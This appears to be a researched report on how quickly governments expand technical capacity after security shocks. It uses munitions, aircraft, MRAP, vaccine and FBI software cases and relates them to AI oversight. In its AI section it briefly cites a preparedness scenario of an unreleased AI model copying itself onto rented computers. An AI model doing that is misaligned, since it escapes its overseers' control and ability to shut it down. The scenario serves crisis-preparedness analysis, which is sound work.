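# How fast governments can scale technical capacity after a security shock

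## What counts as a security shock, as capacity and as delay

After a war, an attack or an alarming technical advance, a government often discovers that it urgently needs something it lacks, such as missiles, laboratories or people who can judge a new technology. It can usually decide within weeks to get what it needs, and the money and the contract may follow quickly, but obtaining it tends to take years. Weapons production has a much longer record of these delays than artificial intelligence, though several governments now want to test the most advanced AI systems, protect them from theft and check on the companies that build them.

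An American order for Stinger missiles shows that production can take far longer than contracting. The United States sent Ukraine large numbers of these shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and then had to replace them. Emergency money reached the Pentagon on 1 May, and contracting staff placed the order within 20 days, according to *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025). *Army Awards Contracts to Accelerate Javelin and Stinger Production* (Ames, 2022), the Army's announcement, dates the order to 25 May, so the figure may be 24 days. The Pentagon and the manufacturer later expected the missiles no earlier than mid-2026, and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026), relaying Military Watch Magazine, reported that the first deliveries began only that year. Halving the contracting time would have brought the missiles forward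 by less than two weeks.

### Shock, capacity and surge

A security shock is a sudden event that makes a government believe it lacks a capacity it urgently needs. This can happen without an attack on that country. In 1973 the United States flew more than 22,000 tons of equipment to Israel during the Yom Kippur War, much of it from working American units, and Loidolt notes that one F-4 fighter squadron was left with no aircraft. A government can also find that it prepared for the wrong event. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for people spreading a disease without showing symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

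Technical capacity means the people, equipment, facilities, legal access and know-how that let a state produce or check something technical at a given rate. In early 2022, the US Army knew how to make 155-millimetre artillery shells, but it could make only about 14,000 a month and later wanted 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI crises. They define a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as containing the deployment of an AI model, and capacity as how much of that capability the government holds. A factory can also have more than one rate. For each missile, Loidolt compares a "1-8-5" rate (one eight-hour shift, five days a week) with the maximum that the same facilities could reach, which may take extra shifts.

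A surge is a temporary rise in output from existing industry, without converting the civilian economy. Mobilisation converts civilian factories and workers to meet a security need, as happened with American car makers in the Second World War. Loidolt places ordinary peacetime production and full mobilisation at opposite ends of a continuum, and treats a surge as either a response in its own right or a bridge to mobilisation. A new shell factory also falls between the two ends, because it adds lasting capacity without converting civilian industry. A surge depends on existing spare capacity, which may be very limited. After Proud Saber 83, an exercise held in 1982, the Pentagon concluded that six months of industrial surge would raise production by a negligible amount. Some components took too long to arrive, specialised equipment was in short supply, and the parts that limited the pace of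 production came from single subcontractors. Four decades later, one of Loidolt's first recommendations is that the department agree on a definition of surge.

### Where the time goes

The delay between a shock and a usable result has seven stages. The table illustrates them with a factory in Mesquite, Texas, that General Dynamics set up with Army money to make the metal bodies of 155-millimetre shells. Most of the dates come from *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), which quotes at length from the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026).

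| Stage | It ends when | At Mesquite |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | officials accept that they lack a capacity | after Russia's invasion in February 2022 |
| Decision | someone with authority sets a goal | 100,000 shells a month across all plants, by October 2025 |
| Money | the legislature provides funds | emergency spending bills for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 |
| Contract | buyer and supplier sign | November 2022 |
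| Building or hiring | equipment and staff are in place | opening ceremony on 29 May 2024 |
| Qualification | the product, or the person, passes the required tests | not reached by March 2026 |
| Accepted output | usable results arrive | none by March 2026 |

The contract came about nine months after the invasion, and the ceremony came another eighteen months later. For the next twenty-two months, the plant made no parts that met the specification.

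The stages can overlap. An undefinitized contract action, the instrument behind the Stinger order, lets a supplier start work before the two sides have settled price and terms. The Department of Defense's *Department Moves Quick to Replenish Weapons Sent to Ukraine* reports that William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in September 2022 that his staff could put one together within a week. A project can also return to an earlier stage. Altman relays a Bloomberg report that General Dynamics will spend $200 million of its own money replacing machinery at the Mesquite plant that failed to meet the required standards, which puts the plant back in the building stage two years after it opened. A programme already in production may also need further qualification. Selinger's *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says* describes a redesigned sensor that had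 to pass its own tests before it could enter the production line.

Defence buyers call the time from deciding to buy something to signing the contract "administrative lead time", and the time from signing to the first delivery "manufacturing lead time". The Department of Defense's *Contracting Fact Sheet* gives production times of two to three years for advanced munitions. Manufacturing lead time depends heavily on whether the supplier has kept a production line running at a low rate (a warm line) or must restart one that has stopped (a cold line), as was the case with the Stinger.

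Neither lead time includes recognition, the stage whose dates are hardest to establish. Proud Saber exposed much the same obstacles in 1982 that Loidolt describes after 2022, so on one reading the Pentagon spent forty years in that stage. A first delivery also doesn't mean that deliveries have reached the planned rate. A "lead time" of two years is therefore clear only if its start and end events are specified.

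### Critical path and bottleneck

When some stages run side by side, adding up their durations overstates the total time. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, determines the earliest finish. After that, the rate of work depends on the bottleneck, the one input whose scarcity limits overall output.

Take an invented case. A government wants a laboratory to test AI models. Fitting out a secure building takes 6 months, buying computers takes 4, and hiring specialists and getting them security clearances takes 12. All of this can start on the same day. A trial run of 2 months then needs the building, the computers and the people together. The earliest opening is therefore

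max(6, 4, 12) + 2 = 14 months.

If a minister pays extra to have the building ready in 3 months instead of 6, the laboratory still opens in month 14, because the specialists still arrive in month 12. If the minister instead spends the money to cut clearances to 9 months, the laboratory opens in month 11. Cutting clearances to 5 months means it opens in month 8 rather than month 7, because the building, which takes 6 months, is then the slowest step.

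Suppose the laboratory is open and has enough computers for 8 tests a month but only enough specialists for 3. It can complete 3 tests a month, so a backlog of 24 models takes 8 months to clear. Doubling the computers would not shorten that time, while doubling the specialists would cut it to 4 months.

The American shell programme has the same problem on a larger scale. One set of plants makes the metal body of a shell, and another fills it with explosive, assembles it and packs it. According to the inspector general's report, the Army is on track to be able to load 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Without Mesquite, the plants that make metal bodies would supply 71,000 a month even if they all met their targets, so about half of the loading capacity would go unused. In March 2026 only one of the three met its target, according to the plant-by-plant account in Breaking Defense's *Army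 well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (Peck, 2026) quotes the report's description of the metal parts as "the limiting factor".

This doesn't make the loading plants a mistake, since the Army had missed its loading goal too and will need the extra lines if the supply of metal bodies catches up. But a new loading plant does not raise output while bodies are short. A reader could easily miss this in the U.S. Army's *Army opens modern projectile loading facility to expand 155 mm artillery production*, which says a plant in Camden will produce 50,000 finished shells a month "when fully operational".

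Officials can also misjudge where the bottleneck will be. At the opening of the new Mesquite factory in May 2024, Janes reported, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth was "confident" of reaching 100,000 shells a month by the end of the year. She said the goal might slip by a month or two, and expected any delay to come from what goes inside the shell. But the shortage turned out to be in the metal bodies, which the factory was meant to supply.

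### What an announcement measures

Announcements of new capacity often conflate money committed, a facility opened, stated capacity and accepted output. Mesquite had the first three but not accepted output.

The inspector general put the money for the plant at $469 million, a figure repeated in CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026). A later investigation, Coburn's *The Army gave General Dynamics $533M to build an artillery plant* (2026), puts it at $533 million. The facility opened with a ceremony, and in the U.S. Army's *Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility* (2024) Wormuth presented it as an important example of the Army modernising its Second World War-era industrial base. The plant's stated capacity was 30,000 metal bodies a month, but its accepted output as of March 2026 was zero.

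Headline figures can overstate the money involved. The $624.6 million in the Stinger order was a ceiling on the final price. A framework agreement is even looser. It states planned purchases over several years, but the government must still appropriate the money and sign the contracts.

Acceptance, by contrast, is a legal term. *Subpart 46.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for purchasing, defines it as the government's acknowledgement that goods or services conform to the quality and quantity the contract requires. The contracting officer is responsible for acceptance and should ordinarily wait until the government has finished its quality checks. Ownership normally passes on acceptance, wherever the goods are, so the government can own something that has not yet arrived. If a defect would cost little, or the supplier has a good record, the officer may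 accept the supplier's certificate in place of an inspection at the source. The sense of accepted output that matters for planning is slightly stricter than the legal one, because it covers only output that has been both delivered and passed by inspectors.

The Army got into trouble at Mesquite partly by trying to save time. Its officials let General Dynamics buy and adapt machinery designed for an older type of shell because the machinery was available and they expected this to be faster than ordering new equipment. They knew the process was unproven and called the plan high-risk, high-reward. Delays in qualification then used up any time the project had saved during the building stage.

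In its revised plan, the Army again proposes a level of capacity, 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers, which it expects to be available by December 2028. According to Breaking Defense, the inspector general replied that the Army had not explained how a plant that had produced no acceptable parts would reach that rate.

Accepted output is a reliable measure but a late one, because it is zero on the day any factory opens, good or bad. Missed milestones are probably the best early sign of trouble. General Dynamics was missing them within seven months of signing, and the Army sent its first letter asking about the schedule in June 2023, almost a year before the ceremony.

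### Why governments want this for AI

When governments talk about overseeing advanced AI, they mean three kinds of work. AI evaluation is testing what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it has dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. AI security is protecting models and the systems around them from theft, tampering and misuse. AI audit is independently checking whether a developer does what its own rules or the law require. The United States and Britain already have public bodies that test models, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) and the UK AI Security Institute. The case for quickly expanding such work starts with leading developers' promises to take specified precautions once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. Mengesha and colleagues note that the published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot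 reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let that agency shut the machines down. Governments have to start hiring before they need those answers.

In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues judged that most of the government capabilities they rated would not be usable in time without active preparation, and that those involving the AI industry's own infrastructure were the least ready. The result is tentative, as they acknowledge, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

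Progress in AI oversight will be harder to measure than progress in shell production. A metal shell body either meets the contract specification or fails it, but AI oversight has no such agreed test. Budgets, headcounts and the number of models tested are easy to announce. The closest equivalent to an accepted shell is probably a finished piece of work that changed what someone did, such as an evaluation that reached officials before a model's release, or an audit finding that forced a developer to fix something.

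## How fast past expansions went

The Stinger order and the Mesquite factory show where time goes inside a programme, but one or two examples are not enough to forecast the next one. People who promise a fast expansion tend to cite famous precedents such as American aircraft production in the Second World War, the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon bought for Iraq, and the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020. All three were real achievements, but they took longer than their reputations suggest because each drew on work that began well before the date from which people usually count.

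### Choosing cases to compare

A fair comparison picks programmes for how they looked on day one, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Fame picks them for the result. Suppose ten programmes start with the same prospects, and three finish in two years while seven take five. The average is

(3 × 2 + 7 × 5) / 10 = 4.1 years.

If only the three quick programmes become famous, a planner who looks up precedents will find an average of two. The real distortion is probably worse, because some programmes never finish and have no duration to average.

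Looking only at successes also makes it hard to tell which methods made programmes fast. If three successes all began production before testing had finished, we would still need to look at programmes that overlapped the same steps and failed before concluding that the overlap made them fast. SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009) raised this worry about the trucks, because analysts and policymakers were invoking the purchase "almost at the level of legend" and might be about to write its methods into general rules. Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, credited the trucks' success partly to top-priority status and emergency money, and judged that neither could practically transfer to other programmes. Top priority helps a programme by putting it ahead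 of others, so it can't be given to all of them.

The FBI's attempt to replace its case-management software after 11 September 2001 went badly despite having money, political backing and an emergency behind it, which makes it a useful counterweight to the three famous successes. The four cases still aren't a representative sample, and an average of them would mean nothing. They can show which steps got shorter under pressure, provided that each case is timed both from the shock and from the start of the earlier work that the programme drew on.

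### Aircraft, 1940–44

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and six days later President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, or about 4,170 a month. American factories delivered 450 military planes that May. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistics, deliveries first passed the target rate in August 1942, fell below it in October and stayed above it from November until the last month of the war. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air force's official history, puts the peak at 9,113 planes in March 1944 and the programme's total cost at almost $45 billion.

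Reaching the target rate therefore took 27 months from the shock. It took eight months if counted from Pearl Harbor, in December 1941, and more than four years if counted from the spring of 1938, when Britain and France began placing orders in the United States.

The foreign orders mattered because they paid for factories. By the end of June 1940 the two governments had committed $72 million to enlarging American plants and speeding up production. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the American programme began. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of The Army Air Forces in World War II, estimates that this brought the peak forward by as much as a year.

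Factories begun after the shock added to output much later. On the day of Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-plane plants authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane. Older factories that had been enlarged supplied most of the planes through the first year of the war. Five big new bomber plants, at Omaha, Tulsa, Kansas City, Fort Worth and Willow Run, delivered a total of 603 planes in 1942, about 1 per cent of the national total, and about 10,000 in 1944.

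The Army Air Forces in World War II also gives average times, which are more useful to a planner than the national totals:

| Project | Average time to full operation |
|---|---|
| Expand an aircraft plant already in production | 21 months |
| Build a new engine plant | 23 months |
| Switch a working plant to a different type of plane | 28 months |
| Build a new assembly plant | 31 months, with the first acceptable plane after 18 |

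Converting a car-engine factory took about as long as building a new engine plant, because making the special machinery took as long as putting up the building.

Counting planes can overstate or understate how much production grew. When deliveries first passed the target rate, in August 1942, 45 per cent of them were trainers and light communications aircraft. Over the next two years the mix shifted towards heavy bombers, so output grew faster by weight than by number. The counts also include planes that were used for parts. The Air Corps had ordered too few spare parts, partly because the White House wanted as many complete aircraft as possible, and by the summer of 1941 it was using about a fifth of its new planes to supply parts for others.

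### Mine-resistant trucks, 2003–08

A mine-resistant ambush protected vehicle (MRAP) is an armoured truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. The need for MRAPs in Iraq has no single start date. In June 2003 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, called improvised bombs his "No. 1 threat" (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform*, 2009). Marine commanders in the field formally requested 1,169 of the trucks on 17 February 2005. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority on 2 May 2007.

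A small contract from November 2006 yielded the first ten trucks in February 2007. Monthly output passed 1,000 in December 2007 and peaked at 1,425 in February 2008. (The chart in Sullivan's testimony mislabels running totals as monthly figures, so the monthly numbers here are the differences between successive totals.) By July 2009 manufacturers had built 16,204 trucks, for which Congress had provided about $22.7 billion.

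A thousand trucks a month is a reasonable target rate, because the Navy centre in Charleston that fitted them with radios and bomb jammers had planned for that number. Industry reached that rate seven months after Gates's decision, a figure that advocates of rapid purchasing can accurately cite, but 34 months after the marines' request and 54 months after Abizaid's remark.

The design was older still. According to HistoryNet, the American designers began by studying vehicles from the Rhodesian and South African border wars, which started in the 1960s. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) found that before the Iraqi insurgency began in 2003, the Pentagon knew that its ordinary Humvees were vulnerable to mines and that third- and fourth-generation mine-resistant designs were available, but it had bought none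 for this kind of war.

Lamb and colleagues conclude that the Pentagon lost about two years deciding whether it had a requirement for MRAP trucks, and that its purchasing system was not the main obstacle. The marines' combat development command stopped processing the 2005 request for the trucks that August because the head of the Marine Corps had chosen armoured Humvees, which a factory was already making. Industry may also deserve some of the blame. Acquisition Talk's *Securing the MRAP by James Hasik pulls the curtains back* (2021) relays Hasik's argument that the companies making such trucks before 2007 were small, turbulent and visibly unready for large orders.

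If Hasik is right, an order in 2005 would not have produced the growth of 2007 two years early. Lamb and colleagues give figures that suggest it might have. Output of armoured Humvees rose from 51 a month to 400 in thirteen months, and output of add-on armour kits from 35 a month to 600 in seven, after congressional staff visited suppliers to clear bottlenecks. But armoured Humvees already had a running production line, and a kit is much simpler than a truck. An earlier order would probably have recovered some, but not all, of the two lost years.

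### Operation Warp Speed, 2020

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. In February Anthony Fauci, who ran the US government's infectious-disease institute, said a vaccine would be usable in 12 to 18 months, a forecast many people doubted, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. The American government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up vaccines, on 15 May. American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, eleven months after the genome was published and ten months after Fauci's forecast. They authorised Moderna's vaccine a week later.

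Before their COVID-19 vaccines, neither BioNTech nor Moderna had sold a product. Both had spent heavily on research for about ten years, as *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* recounts, and private investors had covered the losses. The companies also drew on decades of work on stabilising messenger RNA and on the fatty particles that carry it into cells, which *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* treats as critical preparation. The last stage, which took eleven months, was to fit a known method to a new virus, test the result and start making it.

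Companies developed covid-19 vaccines quickly without skipping the usual trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that development followed traditional practice with some adaptations, such as running trial phases at the same time as each other and as animal studies. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before trials had finished. To reduce the risk of failure, the government backed vaccines that, according to GAO, used different mechanisms to provoke an immune response. Three of the six candidates had American authorisation by the end of April 2021. The programme does not deserve all the credit for the first vaccine, in December 2020, because Pfizer had a large advance order from the government but received no federal money for development.

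Vaccine production lagged behind the first authorisation. GAO reported that the two authorised companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, against the programme's goal of 300 million. American deliveries passed 300 million at the end of April, when roughly 30 million doses were being shipped each week. One obstacle was getting materials. FDAnews' *Vaccine Developers Face Challenges in Scaling Up Manufacturing* describes a plant that waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, suppliers had shipped within a week, even though the government had prioritised 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts by December.

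### The FBI's case files, 2001–12

In September 2001 FBI agents still depended on paper files and an old mainframe system that many of them avoided. That June the bureau had hired a contractor, SAIC, to write replacement software, later called the Virtual Case File, as part of a wider modernisation of its computers. After the attacks Congress added $78 million to speed up the whole modernisation, and the bureau brought the software's due date forward by six months, to December 2003.

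SAIC delivered the system on time, but the FBI refused to accept it. After another year of dispute and a limited trial, the bureau abandoned the system in spring 2005, having spent about $170 million. In an audit published that February, the Justice Department's inspector general put much of the blame on the FBI's poorly defined and constantly changing requirements. Management turnover made this worse. Five people had served as permanent or acting chief information officer since November 2001.

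The bureau hired Lockheed Martin in March 2006 to build the successor, Sentinel, by December 2009. The first phase, a web interface to the old system, went live in June 2007. A later audit by the same inspector general found that by August 2010 the bureau had spent $405 million of a $451 million budget and had received two of the four phases. The bureau then took over the work from Lockheed, had a smaller team build the rest in short cycles, and opened the system to all staff in July 2012, almost eleven years after the attacks.

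The delay came from deciding what the software had to do, not from a shortage of steel, machinery or money. Aircraft designs also changed constantly during the war, but the Army Air Forces had standard planes that worked, so it could accept them from the factory and alter them afterwards. *The Production Record* counts 28 modification centres set up for this work, employing more than 45,000 people at their peak. The FBI had no working version of its software to alter. Of the four cases, the FBI's is the closest to AI oversight, which also lacks an agreed description of the finished product.

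### The dates side by side

Costs are in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The targets for aircraft, trucks and vaccines are quantities or rates, while the FBI target is a working system available to all staff.

| | Aircraft | MRAP trucks | Warp Speed | FBI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 10 May 1940 | June 2003 | January 2020 | 11 September 2001 |
| Decision | 16 May 1940 | 2 May 2007 | 15 May 2020 | early 2002 |
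| First accepted output | at once from old factories; 1942 from the new bomber plants | February 2007 | 11 December 2020 | June 2007 (Sentinel, first phase) |
| Target | 50,000 a year | 1,000 a month | 300 million doses | full system |
| Target reached | August 1942 | December 2007 | end of April 2021 | July 2012 |
| Time from shock to target | 27 months | 54 months | about 16 months | 130 months |
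| Earlier work | foreign orders from spring 1938 | southern African designs from before 1980 | company research from about 2010 | software contract of June 2001 |
| Time from earlier work to target | over 4 years | 28 years or more | over 10 years | 11 years |
| Peak rate | 9,113 a month | 1,425 a month | roughly 30 million doses a week | not applicable |
| Cost | about $45 billion | about $22.7 billion | about $18 billion by October 2020 | about $170 million, then $451 million |

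The vaccines were the fastest case measured from the shock, but one of the slower ones measured from the start of earlier work. For the FBI the two measurements are nearly the same, because the bureau had done only three months of relevant work before the shock. This fits the idea that a shock mostly speeds up the use of what already exists. Four cases can't prove that, and the start dates for earlier work are partly a matter of choice. The aircraft count could reasonably start in the 1920s, and the vaccine count with the first work on messenger RNA.

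### What urgency shortened

The claim that wartime urgency removes delay is hard to test, since all four programmes were urgent and none has a peacetime equivalent. *The Production Record* offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, a list of how long twelve combat planes took from the start of design to the 500th delivery. Excluding the B-17, which was delayed by a lack of orders, the six models begun before 1939 took about 4¼ years on average, and the five begun later took about 3. The emergency therefore coincided with a saving of about 15 months, or 30 per cent. Some of that saving must have come from larger factories and bigger orders as well as from haste. Design work on all twelve had begun by January 1941, so the list includes no plane conceived after Pearl Harbor.

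An emergency seems to shorten approvals only when somebody senior enough uses it to settle disputes. After US Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened to speed up the purchase of mine-resistant trucks, their contracts got a rating that put them ahead of other work, and the Secretary of the Army waived a restriction on where the Pentagon could buy armour plate. But by then roadside bombs had been killing troops for almost four years. In the summer of 1940, just after France fell, aircraft purchasing nearly stopped while manufacturers and Congress argued over profit limits and tax relief. Seven weeks after Congress had provided $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33.

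Changing the order of the work saved more time, and more reliably, but it risked a larger loss if something went wrong. While the 1940 contracts were still held up, the War Department let aircraft makers buy the tools and materials they would need. The Pentagon ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing had begun, and thousands more before it had finished, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). Vaccine makers produced doses before their trials had finished, and would have had to throw them away if the trials had failed.

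Governments also accepted waste that they would not have tolerated in peacetime. The Army Air Forces paid more than $23 million for a plant in New Orleans run by Higgins Aircraft, which had delivered two planes by the end of the war. By late 1943 the country clearly had more munitions factories than it needed. The Pentagon hired nine truck makers in 2007, dropped two of them early, and ended up with 136 vehicles that it never meant to send to the troops. This waste looks defensible compared with relying on a single supplier that might not deliver.

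The supply of machine tools was harder to speed up. Martin's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half of them by then. Almost every major aircraft maker blamed its delays mainly on missing tools at some point between 1940 and 1943. More money could not fix the shortage quickly because the machine tool industry was small, specialised and hard to expand.

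How fast a workforce can grow depends on the type of worker. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944) shows that employment rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943. Manufacturers managed this by splitting skilled jobs into tasks that newcomers could learn, but they couldn't do the same for managers and engineers. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each to more than 100,000 in five years, and one study cited in *The Production Record* identifies the time needed to build working management teams as a principal limit on the expansion. New staff also took time to become productive. Monthly output per worker rose from 21 pounds of airframe in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944, so the industry was still learning in the fifth year of the expansion.

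Governments changed when testing happened but didn't shorten it much. Trials of the MRAPs ran from March 2007 to June 2008 and, unlike in normal practice, troops were already driving the trucks while engineers collected the results. Some of the reliability, mobility and safety problems they found had to be fixed after production. The large vaccine trials had to run until enough volunteers had caught the disease to show a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, and governments couldn't speed that up through contracts.

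Congress gave the FBI $78 million specifically to speed up its new software and the delivery of new computers and networks to its offices, which makes the bureau an unusually direct test of whether extra money speeds up expansion. Installing the computers and networks was routine compared with the software, but the bureau finished in April 2004, about when it had planned to before the attacks.

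## Getting money approved and contracts signed

Extra money did little to speed up the FBI's software, but every programme needs some to start, and a legislature has to provide it. In the United States this takes two kinds of law. An authorisation act sets policy and permits programmes, while an appropriations act supplies the money. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the annual defence authorisation act provides no funds, whatever total its sponsors announce.

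Congress has three main ways to supply money. The regular appropriation is due each year by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins. A supplemental appropriation adds money partway through a year, usually for an emergency. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes out of 100, so a governing party can use it without opposition votes.

To turn a need into a contract, officials have to write a requirement describing what the product must do and plan the purchase. They then issue a solicitation inviting offers, evaluate the proposals, negotiate and sign. They can write the requirement while Congress is still debating the funding, in which case the slower of the two determines when they can sign.

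### How long it usually takes

The American defence budget is usually late. By CSIS's count, the Pentagon has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap budget or a shutdown. Its money for fiscal 2026 was due on 1 October 2025, but the government shut down for 43 days, and the president did not sign the last of the full-year funding until 3 February 2026. Emergency money can come faster. The funds for the Stinger order reached the Pentagon less than ten weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

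Awarding a contract typically takes about a month for small purchases and more than eight months for large ones. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time from solicitation to signature for Pentagon awards above $250,000. Between fiscal 2019 and 2022, the median fell from 36 days to 29 for awards below $50 million and rose from 185 days to 255 for larger ones. The overall median, which Federal News Network gives as 41 days in 2019 and 32 in 2022, is a poor guide to how long a missile order takes because most awards are small. GAO's count also excludes the time officials spend on the requirement and the plan before the solicitation, which can be the longest part, as it was with the mine-resistant trucks. Administrative lead time includes that work because it starts at the decision to buy.

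In Europe, national governments control most defence money and make most defence decisions. The EU budget can support arms manufacturers but can't pay for military operations, and joint decisions on defence generally have to be unanimous. The European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026) describes how this affected the supply of artillery shells. EU leaders called for stronger defences on 11 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, but their governments didn't agree on a plan to supply Ukraine with a million shells until March 2023. The plan was to refund countries that donated from their stocks, buy new shells jointly and subsidise factories. The deliveries were due within twelve months but took twenty. The million included missiles, and probably many shells that countries already had, so the delivery time is a poor measure of how fast new contracts produced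 ammunition.

The EU also needed new laws, and some took much longer than others. The Act in Support of Ammunition Production, which funded the factory subsidies, became law in July 2023, two months after the European Commission proposed it. A regulation to refund part of the cost when countries buy weapons together took fifteen months, from July 2022 to October 2023. Both were emergency measures, but the ammunition act had a specific product and a deadline that governments had already agreed on.

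### What the shortcuts cost

A supplemental appropriation avoids the annual budget cycle, but only if legislators agree on the emergency. In June 2026 the White House asked for $87.6 billion, mostly to cover the war with Iran, which had used up large numbers of American missiles. About $21 billion was for buying munitions faster and expanding production lines. Many Democrats opposed the war, and by late August CSIS judged that Congress was unlikely to pass the request. Supplemental money is also a one-off, so it is better suited to replacing missiles than to providing the steady orders a bigger factory needs.

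Undefinitized contract actions, which let work begin before the price is settled, have grown far larger than the Stinger order. In June 2026 the Pentagon used one worth up to $35 billion for THAAD, an interceptor that destroys ballistic missiles. These contracts are risky because the government pays the supplier's costs during negotiations, which gives the supplier less reason to economise and makes it harder for the buyer to walk away with each month of work. Defense Daily's *Definitized Contracts For Mult-Year Munitions Deals Coming Soon, Duffey Says* reported that the Pentagon's head of acquisition said on 5 December that the first finalised contracts for the year's big munitions deals were days away. By then, the THAAD award had gone more than five months without a final price.

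Awarding a contract without competition saves the time needed to compare offers. But it also removes the easiest evidence that a price is fair, so officials may have to ask the supplier for its costs and wait for a reply. GAO reviewed ten contracts for spare parts that had only one possible supplier and found that late cost or pricing data had slowed seven of them.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law, lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other work and help pay for new production capacity. A priority order shortens the wait for materials after a contract is signed, but the customers it displaces wait longer. It does little to speed up the approvals and negotiations before signing. Congress also has to keep renewing the act. The House voted in July 2026 to extend it through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*,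 but the extension was part of an authorisation bill that Congress had not finished by early December.

Joint procurement should help small countries most, since several small orders can add up to one that justifies a new production line. The countries first have to agree on a product, a supplier and who gets the first deliveries. In 2021 EU members bought only about 18 per cent of their defence equipment together, against the 35 per cent benchmark they set in 2007. Incomplete national data make it hard to tell whether the share has risen since. From the invasion of Ukraine until June 2023, when speed mattered most, 78 per cent of their defence purchases came from outside the EU, which left them more dependent on foreign suppliers.

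### Why a framework agreement is not an appropriation

In 2026 the Pentagon signed framework agreements with several missile makers that set out planned purchases for up to seven years. Under the US Constitution, only an appropriation made by law can release money from the Treasury, so the agreements can't commit Congress to paying. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* describes them as demand signals, meant to give companies enough confidence in future orders to invest in factories and workers.

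The largest of the resulting contracts is for the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor that the Patriot air defence system fires at incoming missiles and aircraft. The first contract came about three months after the framework (Simkins, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin agree to $4.7 billion PAC-3 interceptor deal*).

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the programme gained |
|---|---|---|
| January | Framework agreement with Lockheed Martin | A plan to raise output from about 600 a year to 2,000 |
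| 3 February | Fiscal 2026 defence budget becomes law | Permission for multiyear contracts |
| April | First contract | $4.7 billion |
| 21 April | Pentagon publishes its fiscal 2027 request | A request for 3,203 interceptors, but no money |
| 29 July | Undefinitized contract action | Up to $53.9 billion more, with the price unsettled |
| 5 December | Congress still debating the fiscal 2027 budget | No fiscal 2027 money for the increase |

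The two contracts together are worth up to $58.6 billion, but Congress has not provided that much. The Pentagon could begin the work with money from earlier budgets, and the rest depends on future ones. For fiscal 2027 it asked for 3,203 interceptors, up from 341 the year before. The regular budget request covered only 267 of them, and the other 2,936, or 92 per cent, depended on a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill.

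That bill never passed. In July the House approved a budget plan that allowed $60 billion for defence through reconciliation instead of $350 billion. In August the Senate postponed the vote on its version, which had the same figure. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, so from January Republicans would lack the majorities that reconciliation requires. On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded that "next year we're not considering reconciliation as the path", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

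Some of the money may come through a regular spending bill instead of reconciliation. House appropriators had called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In November, Senate appropriators published a regular defence bill with $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts on nine munitions, including the PAC-3 MSE (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). The bill had not become law by early December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that Congress had enacted none of its twelve regular spending bills by 30 November.

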